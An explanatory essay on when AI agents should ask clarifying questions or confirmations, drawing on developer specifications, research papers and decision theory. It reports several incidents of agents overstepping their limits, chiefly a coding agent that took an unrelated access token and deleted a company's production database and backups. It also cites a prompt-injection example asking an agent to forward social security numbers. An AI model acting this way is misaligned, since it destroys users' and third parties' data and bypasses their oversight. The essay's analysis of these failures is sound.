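# When AI agents should ask for clarification or confirmation before acting

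## Questions, confirmations and the two ways to get them wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. People use agents to book travel, buy goods, edit documents and change software. Their instructions are rarely complete, and some steps cost money or destroy data, so an agent must keep deciding whether to go ahead or ask the user. Developers' written specifications require agents to ask, but also to show restraint in asking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

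### How an agent works

A typical agent consists of a large language model and ordinary software that passes text to the model and acts on its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text, the prompt, to the model. The model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, such as a command that reads a file. If the model produces a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model produces a message, which ends the turn and returns control to the user. The message may be a report that the work is complete, or a question.

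A single turn can run to hundreds of tool calls, and the user need not take part in any of them.

When a chatbot misunderstands a request, the user gets a bad reply and can reject it, but an agent's tool calls act on things outside the conversation. As Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. A travel agent's output is a booking. *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (Rijo, 2026) describes the booking process in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. The user describes a trip, chooses a hotel and asks AI Mode to complete the booking. The process then moves from room type to details, including the cancellation policy, and then to payment through Google Pay. If an agent misreads the destination at the start of a process like this, the user can end up paying for a hotel in the wrong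 place.

Mistakes also carry forward. Each result goes back into the prompt, so an agent that settles on the wrong town early may go on to look up trains to it.

### A hotel in Springfield

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book me a hotel in Springfield for the conference." The agent can read the user's calendar and email, search the web and pay with a stored card. At last count, the US Geological Survey found places named Springfield in 34 states. The calendar lists the nights of the conference but gives the place only as "Springfield", and a web search finds conferences that week in both Illinois and Missouri that could be the right one. In each town, the agent finds a good hotel that offers the same room at a refundable rate and a cheaper, nonrefundable rate.

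The agent could now ask, "Is your conference in Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Missouri?" This is a clarifying question, one whose answer supplies something the agent does not know about what the user wants.

Or the agent might already have chosen a booking and write, "I am about to book the non-refundable room at the Lakeside Hotel in Springfield, Illinois, for the conference nights and charge your card. Shall I go ahead?" This is a confirmation request, in which the agent asks for a yes or no to a specific action or plan it has already chosen. A "check-in" is any point at which the agent pauses to get a clarification or a confirmation.

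Clarifying questions and confirmation requests differ in what the user has to provide. Qoder, a vendor of agent software, makes the same distinction in its documentation: for an approval, the user provides whether to allow the operation, and for a clarifying question, the user provides the actual answer. A yes lets the booking go through and a no blocks it, but a no without a reason doesn't tell the agent whether the town, the hotel or the price was wrong. A yes can also mislead, because a confirmation request protects only against errors that the user can see in it. If the agent had written only "Book the room in Springfield?", the user could have agreed with Missouri in mind and paid for a room in Illinois.

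In working software, the distinction between questions and confirmations is less clear. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models describes two situations in which Claude requests input from the user. Claude may need permission for an action, such as deleting files, or it may have a question, such as which database to use for a new project. The model asks questions by calling a special tool, with one to four questions and two to four options for each. A permission request reaches the user when no existing rule or setting already allows or forbids the action, whether or not the model is in doubt. Besides yes and no, the developer can let the user approve a modified version of the action, block it and suggest another, or approve it and skip the prompt for matching actions in future. A refusal that comes with a reason can give the model much of the information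 it would get from the answer to a clarifying question.

### What an agent can do instead

An agent in doubt has other courses open to it, and some of them resemble check-ins.

The agent can refuse by saying "I can't book this, because there are several Springfields," but that ends the task and leaves the user to start again. A clarifying question asks for the missing information so that the task can continue. Both count as "abstention", because the agent withholds an action either way. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, distinguishes a missing parameter from an ambiguous specification. If the user had given no dates and kept no calendar, a parameter would be missing. "Springfield" is an ambiguous specification because the user named a place but the name fits several. A task with either gap is underspecified, meaning that its instructions omit or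 leave open something that affects the result.

The agent can state an assumption and carry on. If it has been asked to book a hotel in Springfield, for example, it can book a refundable room and write, "I took this to be the Springfield in Illinois. If that is wrong, you can still cancel free of charge." The user then knows exactly what to check, even though the agent has not paused for a check-in. OpenAI's planning instructions for Codex combine asking questions with stating assumptions. *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, a revision of those instructions, says the model should ask early about preferences and offer a few options with a recommended default. If the user doesn't answer, the model should proceed with the default and record it as an assumption in the plan. *Change the prompt for planning and reasoning effort (#9733)*, another version, requires the model to label its suggestions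 as provisional, make them easy to override and treat silence as acceptance. That seems reasonable while the agent is only writing a plan, which the user can read before the agent acts on it. Silence is a much worse basis for a payment, because a user who missed the question during a meeting has not agreed to anything.

The agent can notify the user afterwards. Bolin's example of a closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the hotel version would be "Your room in Springfield is booked." Such a message gives the user a record, but it doesn't show where the agent might have gone wrong, and it comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

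Finally, the agent can find the answer itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs its question-writing model, "Do not ask about data retrievable from tools", and limits it to questions about the user's intent. OpenAI's instructions for Codex similarly separate preferences from discoverable facts. For a discoverable fact, the agent should first search the likely sources. It should ask only if several plausible candidates remain, if the search finds nothing and the agent still lacks something it needs, or if the doubt turns out to be about intent.

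"Which nights do you need?" is therefore a needless question in the Springfield case, because the calendar shows the nights. Asking whether the user means Illinois or Missouri would also be needless if the inbox held a registration email with the venue's address. The same question can be useful or needless, depending on what the agent can look up.

A question can also be needless because the answer makes no difference. An agent can't find out from a calendar whether a guest would prefer the second floor or the third, but most guests would not care. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a helpful test in its instructions to the model, which is whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has a specific intent that they failed to communicate. Most users would accept either floor, but very few would accept either town.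 The choice of rate is harder to classify. Some people always want the cheapest room and others expect their plans to change, so an agent might ask, or might take the refundable rate and mention that it did.

### Under-asking and over-asking

An agent under-asks when it goes ahead without checking with the user and should have checked, and over-asks when it stops to check unnecessarily. An agent that pays for the non-refundable room in Illinois without checking has under-asked, even if Illinois happens to be right, because it had no good reason to choose it. An agent that stops to ask about the floor has over-asked.

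An agent that asks too little can do serious damage. In late April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, gave the coding tool Cursor, running a Claude model, a routine task in a staging environment, which is separate from the live system. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent ran into a credential that did not match and looked for a fix instead of stopping to ask. It found an access token in an unrelated file, then deleted the company's production database and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane was monitoring the agent but could not stop it, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

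An agent should normally search before asking. Here, though, the agent was searching for a way around an obstacle when it needed permission, which it could not get from any file on the machine.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent cited one of its rules, which forbade irreversible commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user explicitly requested them. The model wrote that explanation afterward, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. But it does suggest that a written rule against destructive commands doesn't guarantee that an agent will pause before running one.

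When an agent asks too little, it usually harms the user first, through lost money, lost data or a room in the wrong state. It can also harm people who had no say in what it did. The PocketOS deletion caused a 30-hour outage that also disrupted the platform's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor.

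An agent that asks too often wastes the user's time and attention. In Anthropic's system, an agent that checks in stops working until it gets a response, however long that takes. If a user hands over the Springfield booking before boarding a flight and the agent stops during the flight to ask about the floor, the user loses several hours and possibly the room.

An agent that interrupts for trivial reasons also does indirect harm, because it gives users a motive to turn check-ins off. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings for when and how often it checks back, and that some coders prefer to let it decide more on its own. The same article describes how an agent deleted the data of a developer named Grigorev, who recovered it with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. Grigorev wrote afterwards that letting the agent make and execute changes from end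 to end had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Over-asking is also easier to notice than under-asking, because each unnecessary question takes a little of the user's time. Failing to ask often does no harm, so a user could be happy for months with an agent that never asks, until it does something serious like deleting a database.

### Ambiguity and consequence

Ambiguous requests and consequential actions are separate reasons for an agent to be careful. A request is ambiguous if it fits more than one reading and the user would care which one the agent picks. Consequential actions are those that cost money, affect other people, expose private data or are hard to undo. For example, a request about Springfield, a name shared by many US cities, can be ambiguous, lead to a consequential action, do both or do neither.

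| | Little at stake | Consequential |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear request** | "List hotels near the convention centre in Springfield, Illinois." | "Book the non-refundable room at the Lakeside in Springfield, Illinois, for Monday night." |
| **Ambiguous request** | "What will the weather be like in Springfield?" | "Book me the non-refundable rate in Springfield." |

The list of hotels needs neither a question nor a confirmation. The weather question is ambiguous, but a wrong guess leads only to an unhelpful answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives a more serious example of this type, in which a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a financial table that lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Language models often pick one year without mentioning the other, which can mislead the reader. An agent could avoid this by asking which year the user means or by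 giving both figures with their years. The second option is seldom available when the output is a purchase.

The request for the Lakeside is clear, so the agent has nothing to clarify. Asking for confirmation might still be worthwhile, because the agent could have entered the wrong date, and checking the details is less trouble than paying for a room on the wrong night.

The request for a non-refundable rate somewhere in Springfield is the dangerous one, and it calls for a clarifying question before the agent pays. OpenAI (2025) gives a similar example in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. Sorting the files into folders also depends on such assumptions, but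 a mistake there is easy to undo.

A refundable rate reduces the consequences of booking in the wrong Springfield, but it doesn't clarify which Springfield the user meant. With a refundable room, it may be enough for the agent to state its assumption, provided the user reads it before the cancellation deadline. Even then, the hotels in the right Springfield may be full by the time the user notices the mistake.

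An agent also cannot judge the consequences of a task from the request alone. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others about using AI for mundane tasks after Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Claude's task was to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, and Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox. The request was clear and sounded harmless, so there was nothing to clarify at the outset. A confirmation request could have helped only later, just before the command that removed the files, and only if the agent or the software around it had flagged that command as destructive.

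## What developers' written specifications tell agents to do

Frontier developers around the world have begun to publish specifications like OpenAI's Model Spec, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026), although there is little independent guidance on how to write one. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude models a constitution. Both companies train their models on the aims in these documents, so a clause about when to ask can affect what an agent does for a user who has never read it. Both also admit that their models don't always behave as described.

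### The current Model Spec

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It sets out five core values for the model: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and showing care. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, meaning the model should grasp what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models now take more consequential actions and meet situations that their instructions don't address.

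An agent that is good at working out what people want has less need to ask them, but it may also become confident about wishes the user never had. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. An agent could therefore ask, "Do you want to leave this until tomorrow?", but it could not quietly leave the email in the drafts folder and report that the task was complete.

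According to Mowshowitz, GPT should try to cover every plausible meaning of an ambiguous request, and should seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. It should also check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection, or when an opportunity has come up that they might want to take. Such an opportunity may come up even when the request is clear. For example, if an agent is about to pay for a hotel in Springfield and finds that the conference offers attendees cheaper rooms at the venue, it has a reason to mention this before paying.

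OpenAI also added several pages on the use of context, such as past chats and memories. Remembering a preference can make a question unnecessary. An agent that has booked refundable rooms for the same user on five earlier trips can probably book another without asking. But GPT should not overgeneralise from a user's history or let it override the details of the present request. If the user now writes "get me the cheapest rate", the agent should book the cheapest room even if it is not refundable.

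### Who can switch a rule off

OpenAI assigns each rule in the Spec a level of authority, in a hierarchy it calls the chain of command. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can change, rank next, followed by developer-level rules, user-level rules and guidelines. Users and developers can override a user-level rule only with an explicit instruction, but context alone can be enough to override a guideline. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

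Since the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI has moved one of the main rules on caution, "Control and communicate side effects", from root level to user level. The rule covers the effects an agent has on the world while it works, such as spending money, sending emails, deleting files or passing sensitive data to a website. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, that it has no practical effect, given what users could already do.

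Users could already accept side effects under the 2025 rules by giving an agent wide permission at the start, so the rules may have changed more for developers. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models ranks above its own users in the chain of command, and users may not see the instructions it gives. Such a company could now explicitly tell the model to put speed ahead of caution about side effects. It can't switch the rule off by accident, and a user can't switch it off just by sounding impatient.

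OpenAI kept a related rule at root level. GPT must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that believes it is in a test could use that as a reason to skip check-ins. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action must count as well.

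### The scope of autonomy

OpenAI set out its reasoning about when an agent should pause most fully in the 2025 version. An agent that is booking a trip or coordinating a software release can't practically ask for confirmation at every step. OpenAI therefore required the agent and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", an understanding of what the agent may do without asking again. The scope has three parts:

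- the sub-goals that the agent may pursue
- the side effects that are acceptable, such as time or money spent or data accessed, and how to trade them off against each other
- the points at which the agent must pause for clarification or approval

A product's design can establish the scope of an agent's work before the user types a request. In OpenAI's example, a user has connected ChatGPT to a code editor, selected an option that applies code changes automatically, and asked it to fix a memory leak. The agent edits the code and then reports what it changed. It doesn't need to ask first because the user agreed to automatic edits by choosing that option. For a more complex task, the agent and the user can negotiate the scope in conversation, much as a consulting firm submits a description of the work before starting.

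Once the agent and the user have agreed on a scope, the agent must keep to it, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish within the scope, or if a wider one would give a much better result, it must tell the user and ask for approval. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same limits. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope.

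OpenAI suggested storing the scope as a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Ordinary software can then compare the maximum cost with the price of a flight and block the purchase if it is too expensive, whether or not the model detects the problem. Software can't check a limit such as "don't do anything the user would find surprising" in this way.

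An agent with a narrower scope has to interrupt the user more often. OpenAI wanted scopes to grant only the access needed, following the security principle of least privilege, and to resolve the most consequential doubts about the user's goals. It also wanted them to prevent unnecessary interactions, both while the agent and the user are settling the scope and afterwards. If the scope is too narrow, the agent repeatedly asks the user to confirm trivial actions, and OpenAI warned that this could lead users to approve everything automatically, including consequential actions.

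OpenAI has revised the Spec more than once since then. An August 2026 update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, and in October OpenAI moved or reworded many passages. The 2025 clauses on scope therefore show OpenAI's reasoning at the time, but their exact wording may no longer be current. Overall, Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

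### Unclear instructions and ordinary preferences

The 2025 guidance on unclear requests let the model give a robust answer or make a safe guess, both in conversation and when acting as an agent, stating its assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. When it was acting as an agent and the user's goals were unclear, it also had to err on the side of caution and minimise "expected irreversible costs" from a misunderstanding. Expected costs depend on probability as well as severity, so an agent should worry about a likely misunderstanding that would cause moderate permanent damage, and also about an unlikely one that would destroy something valuable. Mistakes it can easily undo matter much less.

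OpenAI named three situations in which the agent should lean towards asking before any potentially costly action:

- The instruction seems at odds with what the user otherwise appears to want.
- The user may have made a mistake, for example by leaving out the word "not".
- It is unclear where the instruction came from.

In one example of the third situation, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for help with an email summarising it. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user really intended the last request. In another example, the user explicitly tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, which include disabling two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative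 access. The agent should ask for confirmation here too, because the user may not know what the page now contains.

OpenAI balances this caution by saying that the model should generally assume a user has goals and preferences similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being", and so avoid unnecessary or trivial questions. An agent booking a hotel, for example, doesn't need to ask whether the user wants a room with a bed. The assumption no longer applies once the user says otherwise, and it works only for preferences that most people share, so an agent can't use it to work out which Springfield a user means.

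The current version keeps the duty to clarify, at least in substance, and the preference for a safer alternative when one exists. It also adds reasons to check that go beyond unclear wording, such as a request the user might regret.

### The London trip and the crowded inbox

Two of the 2025 examples show how the clauses apply together. In one, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London for March 15–18, with flights from San Francisco, ground transportation and a hotel near Canary Wharf. The user tells it to go ahead and book everything through a saved travel account.

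Before booking anything, the assistant replies with a plan: flights that arrive in London on March 15 and return on March 18, three nights in a hotel, and local transport, all paid for through the saved account. It proposes a $4,000 budget, sets a 24-hour deadline for completing the reservations, and says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights. Then it invites corrections and asks whether it can start booking if it finds an itinerary that fits.

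Here the assistant asks the user to confirm a whole plan, so a single yes covers the flights, the hotel and the transfers. The plan also shows the assumptions most likely to cause trouble. The user never mentioned a budget, and "March 15–18" could mean the days of travel or the days in London. Flights from San Francisco to London usually land the next day, so a user who meant to leave on the 15th can see from the plan that the assistant understood the dates differently.

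The check-in was needed even though the user had already said to go ahead, because permission to book did not cover unlimited spending and nobody had set a limit. Under the agreed plan, the agent has to ask again if the best itinerary costs $4,150. It is less clear whether it has to ask if only a flight with a connection is available, because the assistant described non-stop flights as an assumed preference, not a condition. The plan also doesn't settle whether to save money with a non-refundable hotel room.

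In the other example, the user asks the assistant to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and "deleting old promotional emails from the last 6 months". In OpenAI's preferred response, the assistant warns that both steps could be hard to undo. It proposes to list the newsletters the user hasn't opened in months before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. In the response that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant agrees and starts deleting in bulk, without showing what it will affect or asking about borderline cases.

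Archiving protects the user even from a misunderstanding that the assistant doesn't ask about. In the request, "old" emails "from the last 6 months" could mean emails received in the past six months or emails older than that. If the assistant archives the wrong set, the user can get the emails back. The drawback is that the assistant proposes something other than what the user asked for, and a user who wanted the storage space would have to ask for deletion again.

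### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic takes a different approach. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the constitution as a holistic document that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude and explains the context in which Claude operates. Anthropic emphasises that it gives its reasons as well as its intentions. Mowshowitz describes the contrast in terms of moral philosophy, with OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. In Mowshowitz's view, the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, which removed language about kindness and reduced the material on loving humanity and being curious, has if anything made the two approaches more different.

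The difference affects how an agent would decide whether to ask. An agent trained mainly on rules has to recognise that a case falls under a rule, for instance that deleting files is a side effect. An agent trained on reasons has to understand why people mind losing files. This may help it in cases that no rule anticipates, but its behaviour may be harder for users to predict. In arguing for written defaults in 2025, OpenAI said that a model could in theory derive many of them from higher-level principles, but that doing so during a conversation is impractical and makes the model's behaviour less predictable.

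### "Tidy up my shared drive"

Suppose a user who shares an online drive with a project team tells an agent, "Tidy up my shared drive." The drive contains the user's own drafts, several copies of the same report, and some spreadsheets that belong to colleagues. The user has not said whether tidying includes deleting, or whether "my" covers everything on the drive. The 2025 clauses give firm guidance on some of the possible steps and much less on others.

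| Possible step | What the 2025 clauses settle | What they leave to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the user's own drafts into folders | The agent can go ahead, because the step is easy to reverse and most people would accept any sensible arrangement. | How much rearranging the user would welcome |
| Delete duplicates of the user's report | The agent should show a list first or archive the copies. | Whether a recycle bin that keeps files for 30 days makes the list unnecessary |
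| Move a colleague's spreadsheet | The agent must count disruption to people other than the user as a cost. | Whether a move is disruptive if the agent can reverse it at once |
| Delete a colleague's spreadsheet | The agent should not do this on the strength of "tidy up" alone. | Whose approval would be enough |
| Email colleagues to ask which files they need | The agent should not contact them on its own initiative. | Whether to suggest it to the user |

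The last row follows from a clause about overstepping. In OpenAI's example, a user is having difficulties with a peer, and the assistant may suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message them on its own. In the shared drive case, the agent therefore can't ask the people who could best answer the question.

The chain of command is also awkward to apply to the colleagues. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, so it leaves out a colleague who has given the agent none. OpenAI wanted the model to consider the likely preferences of third parties and to choose methods that disturb them as little as possible, but only the user is available to answer. If the user says "Yes, delete the lot", the agent has the approval that the scope clause requires, even though the spreadsheet's owner has not agreed.

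An agent could avoid most of the difficulty with a plan like the one for London: "I'll sort your own files by project and archive the duplicates. I'll leave the 14 files that belong to Priya and Tom where they are. Is that all right?" The agent doesn't need to ask separately about the colleagues' files, because an ordinary user would not want an assistant to interfere with other people's work. The plan also names the owners, so a user who does want to include their files knows whose they are.

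Under the October 2026 version, offering to archive still makes sense as a safer alternative. If the agent suspects the user would regret deleting a file the team needs, that suspicion alone is now a reason to check. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. For example, if the drive's permissions prevent the user from deleting Priya's spreadsheet, the agent may not pass the job to another agent with wider access.

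The current rules are hardest to apply to the variant in which the user writes, "Delete everything older than two years, and don't check with me." The principle on side effects is now at user level, so an explicit instruction can override it. Another part of the Spec, such as the value of minimising harm, would have to protect the colleagues' files, and the agent would have to judge whether losing an old spreadsheet is harmful enough to justify stopping.

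Anthropic wants Claude to act from good character, so it is natural to ask what a considerate person would do in Claude's place. A considerate person asked to tidy a shared office would not empty a colleague's desk, and this settles the question of deletion about as firmly as OpenAI's rules do. The comparison helps less with moving the spreadsheet, because considerate people disagree about how much of a shared space they may rearrange without asking. In practice, the software around the model may determine the outcome, since a permission rule can block the deletion of a file regardless of the model's conclusion.

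### Whether the clauses are too vague to test

These gaps support the common objection that nobody can test an agent against words in such documents like "trivial", "reasonable" and "proportionate". Two people could read the same record of an agent's work on the shared drive and disagree about whether its question about duplicates was prudent or needless, and both could cite the 2025 Spec. A developer could also defend almost any behaviour afterwards by choosing the clause that suits it.

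In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI concedes that no single mechanical rule covers the grey areas. Instead, it lists considerations, such as reversibility and proportion, that the model should balance against finishing the task quickly and well. It adds short examples, usually with a compliant and a non-compliant response, and often chosen to lie near the boundary between the two. Defaults further reduce the uncertainty by establishing what the model should do when nobody has expressed a preference, and users or developers can change them.

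OpenAI also released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that tries to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of scenarios. OpenAI reports that its models have improved broadly over time, and that a small part of the apparent gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. Many of the clauses can therefore be tested, but graders might still disagree on a case like the shared drive, where the clauses conflict.

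The reply is strongest where compliance with a clause can be checked, such as whether an agent spent more than $4,000 or carried on after its deadline. Whether it asked one question too many is a matter of judgment, and the examples give limited help with it. In the 2025 section on side effects, both responses marked as violations come from an assistant that acted too freely, by deleting emails in bulk or putting a social security number into a web address. Neither shows an assistant annoying the user with a pointless question. The memory-leak example does show an agent correctly going ahead without asking, but the user had switched on automatic edits, so there was little doubt that it should.

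Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the October 2026 version as a whole, arguing that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, where several considerations all favour the same response. Mowshowitz says such examples don't teach the model or a human reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, because they don't show which consideration should win when they conflict. The criticism also fits some of the older examples on asking, though it is not specifically about check-ins. For example, when a pasted article contains an order to send social security numbers to a stranger, the source of the order, the sensitivity of the data and the identity of the recipient would each be reason enough to stop.

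The London trip is more instructive because its considerations conflict. The user has said to go ahead, but the agent still has good reason to pause. An equally useful example for the shared drive might involve a colleague's outdated copy of a report the user wrote, stored in a folder the user manages on a drive that keeps deleted files for 30 days. The user's authority and the 30-day recovery period favour going ahead, while the colleague's ownership favours asking. If OpenAI published an answer to that case, developers and graders would learn much more about when OpenAI wants agents to ask.

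## When a question is worth what it costs

Specifications leave an agent to judge whether a question is trivial or a precaution is proportionate. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to make that judgment with numbers. The argument for asking has three premises: the agent can't find the answer more easily itself, the answer could change what it does, and the loss it can expect to avoid outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. If any of these is false, the information in the answer isn't worth the user's time.

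### Questions that fail the test

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes 30 actions to build the wrong table for a quarterly report, because the user meant fiscal quarters and the agent assumed calendar quarters. A question at the start would have saved that work. But if the agent were about to open a folder containing last quarter's report, with headings that showed fiscal quarters, it could find the answer without asking the user. Gulati and colleagues, who measured how the value of an answer falls as a task goes on, warn that an agent can also ask too early, about things it could have inferred from context it hasn't yet seen.

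The user may not know the answer either. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model simulates the user and dismisses as irrelevant any question that its background information doesn't cover. Such a question takes as much of a real user's time as a good one but gives the agent no information.

The answers to other questions would not change what the agent should do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which some facts are missing from the agent's records and known only to a human or simulated operator. They used optimisation software to compute whether each fact changes the best plan. In one task, the agent has to find the most profitable blend of candy. The best possible profit appears to be $3,250 with the incorrect glucose syrup price in the records, but it is $2,800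 with the true price. The best blend is the same at either price, so the company earns $2,800 whether or not the agent asks, though an agent might well think the $450 difference worth asking about. The true price of maltose does change the blend, and even the safest plan made without it can fall about 9% short of the best profit.

Current models are poor at telling such facts apart. Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that change the plan with similar-sounding ones that don't. Three of the four models they tested asked questions regularly. Those three learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar-sounding ones. Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

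The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a task about planning door-to-door rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't change the best plan by itself, but it does once the agent knows the other missing facts. An agent therefore can't rank its questions once and ask them in that order.

In *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984), Stanford engineer Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on information. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from nothing to $1 million, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything up to $2 million, with every value equally likely. The company does best to bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Howard then asked how much the company should pay to learn either number. Knowing its own costs would raise its expected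 profit by only about $10,000, but knowing the lowest rival bid would raise it by another $281,000, 27 times as much.

The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the costs, but knowing it is worth much more because the company can then control whether it wins the contract, by bidding just below its rival. Some developers reward models in training for information gain, a measure of how far an answer reduces uncertainty, but this measure doesn't capture the difference. Howard's clairvoyant also sets a ceiling on the value of an answer, since no real source can be worth more than perfect information. Users misread questions and misremember dates, so their answers are usually worth somewhat less.

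Some questions aren't worth asking even when the agent can't answer them itself and the answers would change what it does. Suppose a user asks for meeting notes without saying whether to use bullet points or paragraphs. If the agent guesses wrong, the user can ask for the other format and get it within seconds. Answering a question would take the user about as long as correcting a wrong guess, and the user would have to answer it every time, even when the agent would have guessed right.

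### The rule

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p. Acting on a wrong guess costs the user L, and answering a question costs the user c. If the agent goes ahead, it loses nothing with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, it loses c every time but then acts correctly, provided the user gives the right answer. The agent should therefore ask when

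(1 − p) × L > c

Rearranged, this means that the agent should act without asking only when p is at least 1 − c/L.

In the Springfield case, suppose that after reading the calendar and searching the web, the agent is 90% sure the conference is in Illinois. Answering a question takes the user about two minutes, which costs $2 if they earn $60 an hour. If the room costs $200 and is non-refundable, the expected loss from booking it is 0.1 × $200 = $20, so the agent should ask. It would need to be 99% sure to book without asking. If the room is refundable, a mistake might cost $5 in time spent cancelling and rebooking, and the agent would need to be only 60% sure. At 90%, the expected loss is $0.50, so it should book the room and state its assumption.

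The $5 estimate depends on the user noticing the stated assumption before the cancellation deadline. If there is a 10% chance that they miss it and pay $200 for a room in the wrong state, the average cost of a mistake rises to $24.50. The expected loss is then $2.45, so the agent should ask after all.

The certainty an agent needs varies widely with the stakes and with how busy the user is:

| Cost of a wrong act (L) | Certainty needed if a question costs $2 | Certainty needed if a question costs $10 |
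|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60% | None: a question costs more than the mistake |
| $20 | 90% | 50% |
| $200 | 99% | 95% |
| $2,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The cost of a question includes any harm done while the agent waits for an answer, such as losing the room while the user is on a flight. Once that risk brings the cost of asking above $20, asking is worse than booking the non-refundable room on a guess that is 90% likely to be right. The agent might do better than either by booking a refundable room now and asking when the user lands.

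*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure for language models. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each possible answer to a question, it then estimates how well its best action would turn out. It averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, then subtracts the expected result of acting immediately and a penalty for asking. If the remainder is positive, it asks the question.

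Dong and colleagues object to a common alternative, having the model ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, because it ignores the stakes. If a question costs $2, for example, a 95% threshold is too strict for a $20 mistake and far too lax for a $2,000 one. They tested their procedure on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping online, with several costs per question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, and the experimenters set both the stakes and the cost of a question. A working agent has to estimate both, which is often the hardest part.

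### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Doing nothing is often best when an agent is considering something the user hasn't requested, but it isn't useful when the user has asked for a booking. Eric Horvitz analysed this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook email. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

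Horvitz gave each option two values, one for when the user wants the service and one for when they don't. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wants the service, because the question was unnecessary, and better if they don't. This produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the service, one between doing nothing and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting.

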